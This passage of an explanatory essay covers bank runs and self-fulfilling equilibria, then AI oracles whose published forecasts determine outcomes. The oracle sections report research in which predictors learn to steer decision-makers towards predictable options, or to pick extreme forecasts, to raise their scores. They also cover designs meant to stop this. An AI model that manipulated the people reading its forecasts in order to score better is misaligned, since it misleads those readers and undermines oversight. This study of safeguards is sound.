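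More detailed records can also do harm. Bhaskar and Caroline Thomas studied lenders who see a borrower's record for a fixed number of past periods. Such a lender has no reason to refuse someone whose only default is about to drop off the record, since that person has as much to lose from a new default as anyone else. That makes the oldest entry useless, then the next oldest, and so on until lending collapses. Lending can survive if lenders learn only whether the borrower defaulted during those periods, because they can no longer pick out borrowers whose records are about to clear.

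Finally, someone has to report past conduct honestly. Until 2008, buyers and sellers on eBay rated each other, and a study of transactions in 2006 and 2007 found strong evidence that sellers retaliated against bad ratings. Cheated buyers therefore had a reason to keep quiet. eBay responded by letting only buyers leave ratings, which protected honest complaints but left sellers without a record of how buyers behaved.

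## Depositor and creditor confidence that prevents runs

Bank depositors need to trust one another without any memory of past dealings, since most of them have never met. The bank can pay everyone if they leave their money in, but if the others are about to withdraw, a depositor does better to withdraw first. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) introduced the standard model of this problem, and *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) works through it with simple numbers.

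### One bank, two outcomes

A hundred people have 1 unit of money each. They can put it into an investment that they can sell for 1 next year or keep for another year, when it will be worth 2. Twenty-five of them will need their money next year, but nobody knows yet who they are, and nobody will be able to prove that they need it. A person who invests alone will therefore get 1 if they need the money next year and 2 if they can wait.

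A bank can reduce that risk by collecting the 100 units, investing them, and promising 1.28 to anyone who withdraws next year and 1.813 to anyone who waits. If only the 25 withdraw next year, the bank sells 32 units of its investments to pay them. The other 68 grow to 136, which pays the remaining 75 people 1.813 each. Diamond values $c$ units of money at $1-1/c$, so expected utility rises from 0.375 without the bank to 0.391 with it. The gain is worth as much as 2.6 per cent more money in either year.

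But everyone is free to withdraw next year, when the bank would owe 128 units and could raise only 100. If a share $f$ of depositors withdraw then, each person who waits gets

$$\frac{2(1-1.28f)}{1-f}.$$

| Depositors who withdraw next year | What each of the others gets by waiting |
|---|---|
| 25 | 1.81 |
| 40 | 1.63 |
| 50 | 1.44 |
| 60 | 1.16 |
| 70 | 0.69 |
| 79 or more | 0 |

Waiting pays more than 1.28 as long as withdrawals stay below 56.25 per cent, and less once they pass it. If people expect 25 withdrawals, the other 75 wait, and there are 25. If they expect 60, everyone who could have waited withdraws too, and there are 100. The forecast of 60 is wrong but causes a run anyway, whereas forecasts of 25 and 100 both come true. (A trusted AI predictor could bring about either.)

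In a full run, 78 people get their 1.28, the next gets the last 0.16, and the other 21 get nothing. Nobody does better than if the 75 had waited, and most do worse. The calm outcome is therefore a Pareto improvement on the run, even once everyone knows their place in the queue.

A fundamentals-only rule does not favour either the run or the outcome without one, because the investments, the contract and people's needs are the same in both. Neither outcome depends on an extraneous variable or on past conduct. Neither has another equilibrium close to it, since a small change in what people expect would not change what they do. An economist who picks the outcome without a run because withdrawals then match people's needs is adding a requirement that the rule does not contain.

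A stricter rule would accept only a bank whose safety does not depend on what depositors expect of each other. If the bank pays $r$ to those who withdraw early, a run becomes self-fulfilling once the share of depositors expected to withdraw early passes $2/r-1$. This threshold is 100 per cent only when $r=1$, and a bank that pays 1 early and 2 late gives people nothing they could not get by investing alone. In this example, any bank that insures people against needing cash early therefore depends on their confidence, unless something else prevents a run.

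### Runs that start with a sunspot

Nobody would put money in a bank if they knew a run was coming, so a run can be part of an equilibrium only if people think it unlikely when they deposit. In Diamond's example, even a tiny chance of a run would deter them, because ending up with nothing has a utility of minus infinity. If the bank instead shared its assets equally in a run, everyone would get 1, and people would still deposit if the chance of a run were below about 4 per cent.

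Peck and Shell (2003), in *Equilibrium Bank Runs*, worked out how much risk of a run a bank should accept. In their example, Ann and Ben deposit 3 units each. Each has an even chance of needing money early, and would then value it about ten times as highly. Investments grow by 5 per cent if the bank leaves them alone. If runs never happen, the best contract pays 3.1481 to the first person to withdraw early and 2.8519 to the second. If only one withdraws early, the other gets 2.9945 by waiting.

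Suppose Ann can wait but expects Ben to withdraw whatever happens. Waiting gives her 2.9945. Withdrawing gives her 3.1481 or 2.8519 with equal probability, because she does not know which of them will be first in the queue. The average of 3 is just enough above 2.9945 to make up for the risk, so she withdraws too. Suppose also that both see the hall clock after they have deposited, and both withdraw if it has stopped. The resulting run is an equilibrium, with the clock acting as a sunspot.

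The bank could rule this out by paying the first person slightly less.

| | First to withdraw gets | Welfare if calm | Welfare in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best contract if runs never happen | 3.1481 | 0.27396 | 0.00519 |
| Best contract that rules out runs | 3.1463 | 0.27158 | |
| No bank | | 0.06684 | |

Ann and Ben are better off with the first contract, despite the occasional run, if the chance of a run is below about 0.88 per cent, and with the second if it is higher. An economist who excluded sunspot equilibria would recommend the first contract in either case, much as Woodford's central bank chose slow money growth.

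The calculation assumes that the chance of a run is the same for every contract that allows one. Peck and Shell accept that it might be lower when people have only a slight reason to join in, as Ann does here. The result also depends on what people know about the queue. Green and Lin had found that flexible contracts eliminate runs if depositors know roughly when they arrive. The last person to arrive does better by leaving the money to grow. The second-last can count on that and does the same, and so on back to the first.

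Fear of a run can do harm even if no run happens. In the model in *Anticipated Bank Runs* (2016), creditors withdraw some of their funds when a run becomes more likely, which raises the cost of credit and lowers asset prices.

### When depositors have slightly different information

A model with two equilibria does not determine how likely a run is. Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, get a single equilibrium by giving depositors slightly different information, a method called global games. In their model, the probability that the bank's investment succeeds depends on the state of the economy, which each depositor estimates privately with a small error.

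If the estimate is bad enough, a depositor withdraws even if everyone else who can wait does. If it is extremely good, they wait even if everyone else withdraws. Goldstein and Pauzner get this second range by assuming that the investment's early sale value also rises when the economy is doing extremely well. Someone whose estimate is just outside the bad range knows that many others have estimates inside it and will withdraw, so they withdraw too. That gives people with slightly better estimates a reason to withdraw, and so on upwards. The same reasoning works downwards from the good range, and the two meet at a single cut-off.

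Diamond's numbers show where the cut-off lies. Suppose the investment pays 2 with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing, a quarter of depositors need cash early, and the rest care only about the average amount they get. When errors are tiny, a depositor exactly at the cut-off has no idea how their estimate ranks among the others. They therefore treat every share of withdrawals $n$ between 25 and 100 per cent as equally likely. At the cut-off, withdrawing for $r$ must be worth as much as waiting:

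$$1-\frac{r}{4}+\ln r \;=\; 2p\int_{1/4}^{1/r}\frac{1-rn}{1-n}\,dn.$$

| Early payment $r$ | People withdraw even if others wait when $p$ is below | People run when $p$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.05 | 53% | 66% |
| 1.10 | 57% | 80% |
| 1.15 | 61% | 95% |

With an early payment of 1.10 and a 70 per cent chance of success, waiting is worth 1.35 on average if only depositors who need cash withdraw. The others would rather wait in that case, but they run because each expects the rest to run. At Diamond's early payment of 1.28, they would run even if success were almost certain.

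Fundamentals alone therefore determine whether there is a run, and at $p=70$ per cent they produce the worse outcome. Goldstein and Pauzner call these runs panic-based for that reason. The calm outcome is no longer an equilibrium here, so no economist has excluded it. But the example shows that an outcome can depend only on fundamentals and still be a coordination failure.

The bank can make runs less likely by promising less to people who withdraw early, though people then get less insurance. Goldstein and Pauzner find that the bank should still pay early withdrawers more than 1, provided the range in which an early sale is efficient is small, but less than it would pay if runs were impossible. Elamin replies in *On the Non-Optimality of a Diamond-Dybvig Contract in the Goldstein-Pauzner Environment* that this kind of contract is the best one only under a condition on people's utility when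 they have almost nothing, and that the best contract might not be open to runs at all. Mitkov (2025) applies the same idea to sunspots. If each person sees the sunspot with a tiny error, the model sometimes gives a single probability that people will act on it.

### Suspension, insurance and emergency lending

The bank in Diamond's example could prevent the run by refusing to pay more than 25 people next year. Anyone who waited would then get 1.813 whatever the others did, so nobody who could wait would withdraw, and the bank would never have to turn anyone away. This works because the bank knows that exactly 25 people need cash. If the number might be 30, stopping after 25 withdrawals would sometimes leave five people without money when they needed it.

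Depositors also have to believe that the bank will suspend payments in time if a run starts. *Banking Panics and Policy Responses* drops the usual assumption that the authorities can commit in advance, and finds that self-fulfilling runs then emerge easily. This is because some of the people still in the queue once a run has begun really need their money, and the authorities will want to help them. *Preventing Bank Runs* (Andolfatto, Nosal and Sultanum, 2014) proposes a contract that rewards depositors for telling the bank that they believe a run is on. The bank then suspends payments, and this threat can be enough to prevent the run.

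Deposit insurance removes the reason to run without turning anyone away. If the government guarantees 1.28 to those who withdraw and 1.813 to those who wait, anyone who can wait always does better by waiting. If everyone withdrew anyway, the bank would be 28 units short. Unlike a private insurer, the government can promise to cover this shortfall without holding reserves, because it can tax.

Insured depositors have little reason to care what the bank does with their money. Suppose the bank has owners who keep any surplus, and after paying the first 25 people it can move its remaining 68 units into a gamble that returns either 2.6 or 1 per unit, with equal probability. The gamble returns 1.8 on average, less than the safe return of 2. But the bank owes its depositors 136, so the safe investment leaves the owners with nothing, while the gamble gives them about 41 if it succeeds. If it fails,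 the government has to cover the shortfall of 68. Goldstein and Pauzner point out that a bank that does not bear the full cost of a run will also promise too much to people who withdraw early.

A central bank can also lend to the bank so that it doesn't have to sell its investments early. If all 75 people who could have waited demanded 1.28, the bank would need another 96 units. It could borrow them and easily repay the loan, because its remaining investments will be worth 136 a year later. Depositors who know this have no reason to run. But if the investments were going to be worth only 80, the central bank would lose money, and in a crisis it may not be able to tell whether the bank can repay. Depositors may also doubt that the central bank will lend at all. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz blamed the severity of the Great Depression in the United States partly on the Federal Reserve's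 failure to lend to banks.

A fundamentals-only rule allows all three remedies, as it allowed the school's promise to redeem stickers. That promise cost nothing as long as people believed it, but deposit insurance can encourage banks to take risks even if there is never a run.

### The European Central Bank in 2012

Governments that have to keep borrowing to repay old debt can face runs too. Suppose a government needs to borrow 100 for a year, and lenders want an average return of 4 per cent. There is a 90 per cent chance of a good year, in which the government will have 130 to repay them, and a 10 per cent chance of a bad year, in which it will have 106. If it cannot pay in full, it pays nothing. At 4 per cent interest it owes 104 and can always pay. But if lenders fear that it will default in a bad year, they charge 15.6 per cent to make up for the risk. It then owes 115.6, which is more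 than the 106 it has in a bad year, so it defaults.

If a central bank offers to lend at 5 per cent, the government will never owe more than 105, which it can always pay. Private lenders then accept 4 per cent, and the central bank lends nothing.

The European Central Bank (ECB) tried something similar in 2012. In July, when Spain was paying more than 7 per cent to borrow for ten years, the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September the bank announced that it would buy unlimited amounts of short-term bonds from governments that accepted the conditions of a rescue programme. It never bought any bonds under this plan, but Carlo Altavilla, Domenico Giannone and Michele Lenza later estimated that the announcements lowered two-year Italian and Spanish yields by about two percentage points and barely changed German and French ones.

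Economists disagree about how much of the earlier stress was self-fulfilling. Paul De Grauwe and Yuemei Ji argued that much of the rise in yields in 2010 and 2011 had little connection with changes in debt or other fundamentals. Luigi Bocola and Alessandro Dovis studied the maturities at which Italy chose to borrow and inferred that self-fulfilling fears explained only a small part of its higher borrowing costs. Germany's central bank opposed the programme, partly because it thought differences in yields reflected differences in governments' policies.

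The fall in yields could also reflect a subsidy. Suppose the government in the example would have only 102 in a bad year. It would then default in bad years even at 4 per cent, so 15.6 per cent would be the only equilibrium rate. A central bank's offer to lend at 5 per cent would still lower the rate, but it would be a subsidy, because the bank would get back only 94.5 on average for every 100 it lent. The ECB bought no bonds, which is some evidence that its offer was not a subsidy, but investors may have held the bonds at low yields because they believed the ECB would buy them if things got worse.

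### March 2023 and the laboratory

Real bank runs are also hard to classify. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) recount in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* that when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, depositors tried to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day. Most of its deposits were above the insurance limit, and rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds. Rajan and Ruaño (2026) summarise two studies of that month in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*. One used payments data to identify 22 banks with run-like outflows, which came mainly from a few large depositors and hit banks with weak balance sheets. The other found that Twitter activity helped fuel the run.

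Both findings could fit Goldstein and Pauzner's model, which predicts panics at weak banks, including some that would have survived if depositors had waited. The authorities responded with two of the remedies above. They guaranteed even the uninsured deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, and the Federal Reserve offered other banks loans against their bonds at face value.

Experiments can hold the quality of a bank's assets fixed. For *Experimental Evidence of Bank Runs as Pure Coordination Failures*, Arifovic, Jiang and Xu (2011) ran eight sessions of ten students each in Canada and China. Everyone got 2 if they all waited and 1 if they all withdrew, and nobody needed early cash. The researchers changed only the early payment, which determines how many people must wait for waiting to earn more than withdrawing.

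| Early payment | Share who must wait for waiting to pay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 to 1.33 | 10% to 50% | No runs in any session |
| 1.54 | 70% | Three groups ran from the start, three slid into a run, two mostly waited |
| 1.67 and 1.82 | 80% and 90% | Runs in every session |

Students ran on a sound bank when its contract required them to trust one another a lot, and left their money in when it required little trust. In the published version, Arifovic, Jiang and Xu (2013) report that results in the middle range also depended persistently on a group's earlier experience. Diamond's bank, where at least 58 per cent of those who can wait must do so, would fall between the groups that never ran and the groups that were hard to predict. This pattern fits the bank-run experiment that Fehr and colleagues cited, in which sunspots mattered only when people were very unsure of one another.

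Garratt and Keister (2009), in *Bank runs as coordination failures*, found that runs were rare when the number of people who had to withdraw was known, but frequent when it was random. Suspending withdrawals also does harm when that number is random, so it works least well where runs are most likely.

Some depositors run even when they have no good reason to. In an experiment reported in *Panic bank runs* (Kiss, Rodriguez-Lara and Rosa-Garcia, 2018), people withdrew after seeing others do so, although in theory they should have waited. A remedy that makes waiting the best choice might therefore not stop every run. In a later experiment (Kiss, 2022), letting depositors move their money into a priority account reduced both this kind of panic and runs caused by a coordination problem.

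### Runs among AI depositors

People increasingly take financial advice from AI. *Machine Spirits* (2026) cites a Lloyds Banking Group report that found 56 per cent of British adults had used AI in the previous year to help manage their money. Fu and colleagues tested what might happen if AI agents made the withdrawals themselves. Fifteen AI depositors, all using the same language model, decided over twelve rounds whether to leave their money in a bank that would survive if they stayed. The test was repeated five times with each of seven models, and the bank failed in 27 of the 35 trials. It failed every time with four of the models and never with one.

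The failure rate is not a forecast for real banks, because the researchers chose conditions in which both outcomes were possible. The method may also have made withdrawals more likely. Each agent stated a probability of withdrawing and the simulation drew the decision at random, so an agent that stated 10 per cent in every round would have a 72 per cent chance of withdrawing at some point.

The bank failed in 9 of 35 cases when depositors could form a coalition whose members had to give notice before withdrawing, and in 16 when the bank could pay depositors to commit. The payments added to the bank's debts, so it made few offers. A coalition that formed early gave the remaining depositors a reason to stay, but it did not help with every model. With one model, the bank failed all five times with or without a coalition.

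Different kinds of AI may also fail in different ways. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had AI investors decide whether to withdraw their money from a mutual fund. Investors that learned by trial and error coordinated well, but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default. Language models seemed to understand the equilibrium but held differing beliefs about it, which made them harder to predict.

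Rajan and Ruaño used a language model to simulate depositors who read one another's posts. Runs were more likely and faster when depositors had more connections, even with the bank's finances unchanged. They consider this finding more useful to regulators than a sunspot, which nobody can measure in advance or include in a stress test.

AI traders may also react too fast for a central bank that decides what to do only once a crisis has begun. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* therefore recommends automated crisis facilities. Naked Capitalism's *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI Threats to Financial Stability* (2024) adds that if AI traders know that a central bank will step in when prices fall by a certain amount, they will not coordinate on strategies that pay only if prices fall further. This is the ECB's method with the rule published in advance. It has the same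 drawback as deposit insurance, because traders who know where the central bank will stop a fall can take more risk.

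## What is lost when an AI predictor may not choose among self-fulfilling forecasts

An AI system that only answers questions can still affect whether a bank fails, because depositors may act on its answers. AI researchers call such a system an oracle, and some hope that it would be safer than an AI that acts on its own. But Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that if an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely, the oracle is "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it".

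Suppose a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and readers see it before deciding whether to withdraw their money. In an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a forecast of $x$ changes the probability of a run to

$$f(x)=x-\tfrac32(x-0.1)(x-0.6)(x-0.9).$$

The second term is zero when $x$ is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so each of these forecasts is self-fulfilling. Fundamentals are the same in all three cases, so something else has to determine which forecast the AI should publish.

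Most people would want the predictor to publish 0.1. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein discuss a similar case in which a trusted oracle can make share prices rise or fall by predicting that they will. They say the oracle would ideally choose the forecast that is better for humanity. But it would need the right goals to do that, and oracles were meant to avoid the need to give an AI the right goals. Much of the work on oracles therefore tries to remove this choice.

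### What accuracy scoring rewards

Developers might hope that rewarding accuracy would settle which forecast a predictor should give. The usual method is a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect the best score if they report the probability they believe. Under one such rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with a bank run counted as 1 and no run as 0. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent whatever anyone forecasts, a forecast of 0.3 has the lowest average penalty.

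With the bank, the forecast also changes the odds, and the average penalty is

$$f(x)(1-x)^2+\bigl(1-f(x)\bigr)x^2.$$

| Forecast chance of a run | Actual chance after the forecast | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent have the same penalty, so the AI has no incentive to choose the one that makes a run unlikely. It scores best by announcing that a run is certain. That forecast is slightly wrong, but it makes the outcome more predictable than any accurate forecast would.

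Oesterheld and colleagues show that both problems are general. At a self-fulfilling forecast, the average penalty is $x(1-x)$, which falls as $x$ approaches 0 or 1. If the calm forecast were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the forecast of 0.9 would score better. They also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-fulfilling unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In their simulations with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

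A different scoring rule can help when there are only two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a self-fulfilling one. But these rules are impractical because they have to penalize the same small error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. They also still favour either the highest or the lowest self-fulfilling forecast, so whoever picks the rule in effect picks between the run and the calm. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee forecasts arbitrarily close to self-fulfilling ones.

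Developers can also train the AI without rewarding it for its influence. At each step they treat the last result as fixed, train the AI to forecast it, publish the new forecast and observe the new result. If the newspaper starts with a forecast of 0.5, the chance of a run is 0.476. Publishing 0.476 lowers the chance a little more, and the forecasts eventually settle at 0.1. If the newspaper starts at 0.7, they settle at 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues think an AI trained like this could be safer, since its forecasts are honest and it does not select among them for any purpose. Whether a run is likely then depends on the starting forecast.

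*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways an AI could come to exploit its influence without anyone intending to train it to. For example, a system might learn to search possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score. Or it might learn only from historical data, in which its own forecasts never affected anything. Such data cannot show how the system will behave once people start reading its answers.

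### Predictors that compete

In Hudson's proposal, a human decision-maker asks what would happen under each available option and then picks one. A single predictor can still affect which option the person picks, even though this arrangement seems to remove its influence.

Hudson illustrates this with an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. Option A leads to a good result half the time and option B a quarter of the time. The predictor's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that follows the decision. If it reports honestly, the decision-maker picks A and the expected score is −0.69. If it says A works only 20 per cent of the time, the decision-maker picks B, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

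Suppose instead that there are two predictors, and each receives its own score minus the other's. If both say that A works 20 per cent of the time, the decision-maker picks B and each predictor expects to get zero. Now suppose one reports the true 50 per cent. A decision-maker who uses the more favourable forecast for each option then picks A, and the honest predictor expects to outscore its rival by 0.22. A predictor no longer gains by steering the decision-maker towards a predictable option, because that makes the task easier for both predictors.

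Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this arrangement, the decision-maker gets the option they would prefer if they knew the true probabilities. No other kind of scoring achieves this unless it treats some outcomes or options differently from others. He also tested the idea on small neural networks that forecast the results of eight possible actions. With ordinary scoring, the networks learned to influence the choice, their forecasts across the actions became less accurate, and the decision-maker stopped gaining from further training. With competitive scoring, both accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving. The test was a toy problem, and the proofs assume that all the predictors have the same information.

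Conditional forecasts can help even when no ordinary forecast would come true. In a simplified example from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025), a government imposes social distancing if a forecaster says that many Covid cases are likely, and distancing prevents them. If the forecaster says that few cases are likely, the government does nothing and many people fall ill. Either forecast is therefore wrong, but the forecaster can correctly say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it.

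But the condition has to cover every route by which the forecast affects the outcome. A forecast of a bank run affects the outcome through thousands of depositors, and the newspaper cannot ask what will happen under each combination of their choices. A government could ask what would happen if it guaranteed deposits and if it did nothing, but if it did nothing, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 could all still be self-fulfilling.

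Boeken and colleagues find that ordinary scoring rules can fail even for well-chosen conditional forecasts. One of their remedies scores a forecaster by an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the probabilities it brought about. This removes the reward for making the world more predictable. But the gap is zero for every self-fulfilling forecast, so forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 for the bank would still get the same score.

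### Forecasting what would happen if nobody read the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke remove the choice by asking the oracle for the baseline, which is what would happen if nobody read its answer. Occasionally, at random, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. The oracle therefore does best by predicting the baseline, and it can't increase its reward by manipulating readers.

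They tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of fictional companies. One company would make a profit of 6 if nobody saw a forecast. If people do see one, the profit is 70 per cent of that plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network learns to answer 6, and the profit turns out to be

$$0.7\times6+0.6\times6=7.8.$$

The answer is a correct baseline but an incorrect forecast. More training does not help, because the network's output is already exactly right for the question it was given. The only self-fulfilling forecast is 10.5, since $4.2+0.6\times10.5=10.5$. Under this rule, the company gains 1.8 over having no forecast but misses out on a further 2.7.

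Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that forecasts made on the assumption that nobody will read them describe the wrong world, because people who ask an oracle a question intend to read the answer. This is a good objection to using the baseline as a forecast, but the baseline can still be useful to someone who knows it rests on that assumption.

The rule can also keep people in a bad outcome even when the oracle makes no error. Suppose the children in the playground would refuse stickers if they heard no forecast. The oracle then predicts that stickers will buy nothing, which is true whether or not the children hear the prediction. Predicting that stickers would be accepted would have been just as accurate, and better for the children.

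Insisting on self-fulfilling forecasts can also be dangerous. The forum post *Predicting perverse donors* describes a donor who has written a cheque for £1,000,000 but asks the recipient to predict the amount, and then gives £1 less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is zero. If the donor instead gives £1 more than the prediction, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The amount on the original cheque makes no difference in either case. In the post's more realistic example, an AI predicts that a profitable company will make no profit next year, and the owner closes it, assuming that the AI has foreseen a disaster. Asking for the baseline instead would have protected the company.

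That protection is weaker when there are several oracles. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask an oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle's forecast leaves out the effect of its own answer but includes the effect of people reading the other's. Only a self-fulfilling forecast is then stable. In the profit example, if people would react to either forecast in the same way, each oracle would add 60 per cent of the other's forecast to 4.2, and both would end up at 10.5. If there are several self-fulfilling forecasts, the two oracles could settle on any of them.

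LawZero, an AI safety organisation, is developing a predictor with no goals of its own, called the Scientist AI. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking this predictor how likely an event would be if its answer were $q$, for various values of $q$. The replies trace out the reaction function. Unlike forecasts of what would happen if nobody saw the answer, they take readers into account, so Heitzig's objection does not apply to them.

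But someone still has to decide which answer to publish. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the consistent prediction that commits least about the future, but they do not define this. The obvious definition is the forecast closest to even odds, in which case the newspaper would publish 0.6 and a run on the bank would be more likely than not. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) leave the selection to separate software that follows audited criteria.

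### Answering with a set of forecasts

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities and that a fixed rule determine the set. He accepts that the answer will influence people, since that is why they ask for it. He wants to leave the oracle nothing to choose, so that a capable system cannot pick answers that bring about outcomes it prefers.

Readers may narrow the set down. Someone who hears "between 10 and 30 per cent" may act as if the answer had been 15. So Heitzig requires the set to contain whatever would happen under every narrower reading of it, and nothing else. If $f(C)$ is the probability that results from announcing the set $C$, the requirement is

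$$C=\{f(C') : C'\subseteq C\}.$$

One can build the smallest such set step by step, starting with the baseline, which is the value that would result if the oracle gave no answer. The next step adds the value that would result if the oracle announced the baseline. Later steps do the same for every combination of values found so far, until no new values appear. If the process never ends, the set must also include the values it approaches. The result is called a least fixed point because another round would add nothing to it and every other set that meets the requirement contains it.

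Heitzig's main example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and a high forecast brings in money and effort. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are self-fulfilling, but 0.8 is unstable, because a slightly lower forecast leads towards 0.1 and a slightly higher one towards 0.9. With no forecast, the startup's chance of success is 0.4.

The smallest answer starts from that 0.4. If the oracle announces 0.4, investors are discouraged and the chance falls to 0.31. Announcing 0.31 lowers it to 0.23, announcing 0.23 lowers it to 0.17, and so on towards 0.1. When responses to combinations of values are included, the answer contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus some scattered values up to 0.40. It contains 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9, because every step from 0.4 leads downwards.

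Heitzig also describes an even-handed variant, which starts with the baseline and all the self-fulfilling forecasts. In the example, it reports everything from 0.1 to 0.9. He assumes that people respond to the midpoint $m$ of the range they hear, but that a wide range unsettles them and pulls the result back towards 0.4. If $w$ is the width of the range and $g(m)$ is the chance of success after a single forecast of $m$, the chance after a range is

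$$(1-0.6w)\,g(m)+0.6w\times0.4.$$

This makes it possible to compare the announcements by their effects.

| Announcement | Startup's chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 90% |
| Smallest set (0.10 to 0.40, with gaps) | about 22% |
| Even-handed set (0.1 to 0.9) | about 41% |

The smallest set leaves the founder worse off than if she had never asked, and the even-handed set barely changes her chances. A single forecast of 0.9 would be just as honest and would more than double her chances.

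Heitzig argues that leaving out 0.8 and 0.9 is right because a founder who honestly starts from 0.4 will not reach them, however many times she asks and acts on the answer. He also rejects extending the answer to the nearest stable forecast. That answer might not remain true once people had read it, and choosing it would mean pursuing an outside objective, which he wants to prevent.

This is a good defence of the answer as a description of where people's beliefs would go on their own, but a weaker reason not to tell the founder about 0.9. She and her investors don't need to move there in small steps from 0.4, because a trusted forecast of 0.9 would take them there at once. They fail to reach the better outcome partly because the oracle does not mention it. Heitzig's argument is about safety, though, and he does not claim that his rule gives people the best result. He leaves open the choice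 between the smallest set and the even-handed one. People would have to make that choice in advance, without the oracle.

### One bank, two starting points

The smallest answer is simpler if the oracle has to report an unbroken range. Heitzig proves that the range then runs from the baseline to the self-fulfilling forecast that people would reach from there by repeated asking. This holds if a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, small changes in the forecast never cause jumps, and a range never provokes a response outside the responses to the single values in it. (The startup example breaks the last condition, which is why its smallest set has gaps.)

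A constructed example, which is not Heitzig's, shows what this could mean for a bank. Suppose an oracle forecasts the share of depositors who will withdraw. A quarter of them need their money and always do. Nobody else withdraws if the forecast is 0.45 or less. Above that, the share rises in a straight line until everyone withdraws at a forecast of 0.72:

$$f(x)=0.25+\tfrac{25}{9}(x-0.45)\qquad\text{for } 0.45\le x\le 0.72.$$

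The self-fulfilling forecasts are 0.25, 0.5625 and 1. The middle one is the point at which waiting stops paying in Diamond's bank.

If 60 per cent of depositors would withdraw without a forecast, announcing 60 per cent raises the share to 67 per cent. Announcing 67 per cent raises it to 85 per cent, and announcing 85 per cent makes everyone withdraw. The range is therefore 60 to 100 per cent. If 50 per cent would withdraw without a forecast, announcing 50 per cent lowers the share to 39 per cent, and announcing 39 per cent lowers it to 25 per cent, so the range is 25 to 50 per cent. The table shows what depositors do if they respond to the midpoint of any range they hear.

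| Rule | Announced, baseline 50% | Then withdraw | Announced, baseline 60% | Then withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | | 50% | | 60% |
| Baseline only | 50% | 39% | 60% | 67% |
| Smallest range | 25–50% | 25% | 60–100% | 100% |
| Even-handed range | 25–100% | 74% | 25–100% | 74% |
| Calm forecast | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

When the baseline is 50 per cent, taking away the oracle's choice does no harm, because the smallest range brings about the calm outcome. When the baseline is 60 per cent, the same rule turns a serious loss of deposits into a full run. The calm forecast is still self-fulfilling, but the oracle is not allowed to give it. Depositors cannot reach the calm outcome by reading the range optimistically either, because even if they act on its most reassuring value, 60 per cent, 67 per cent withdraw.

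The even-handed range includes 0.25, and depositors would stay calm if they all acted on that value, but the range gives them no reason to pick it. If they act on the midpoint instead, more of them withdraw than if the oracle had made no forecast, whichever baseline they start from.

Two banks with identical assets, contracts and customers can have different baselines simply because depositors at one have heard more gloomy talk. A rule that starts from the baseline therefore removes the oracle's preferences from the outcome, but the outcome still depends on what people already happened to expect as well as on fundamentals. A trusted forecast can also bring that outcome about faster.

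Even the baseline may depend on the oracle. Heitzig defines the baseline as what would happen if the oracle declined to answer. Depositors used to a daily forecast might find its absence alarming, which could move them from 50 per cent to 60.

Even so, an oracle should not necessarily be free to choose. If nobody knows what a powerful system would choose or why, it may be reasonable to accept losing the calm forecast at some banks to prevent the system from steering everything else. How much is lost also depends on what other policies are in place. If depositors fully trust a government guarantee, a quarter of them withdraw regardless of the forecast, so only one forecast is self-fulfilling. Heitzig proves that his set shrinks to a single value when the forecast does not affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using a model that gives self-fulfilling forecasts only where there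 is exactly one such forecast and it is desirable. For the bank, that would mean guaranteeing the deposits before publishing the forecast.

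## Choosing the better forecast openly

Heitzig's rule stops an oracle from steering people, but it also prevents anyone from choosing the calm forecast. Bengio and colleagues' July 2026 design allows that choice but separates it from prediction. A predictor estimates probabilities, and separate software called the scaffold decides what to publish. The scaffold must follow criteria that people have written in advance and that auditors can check.

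### Keeping the choice away from the predictor

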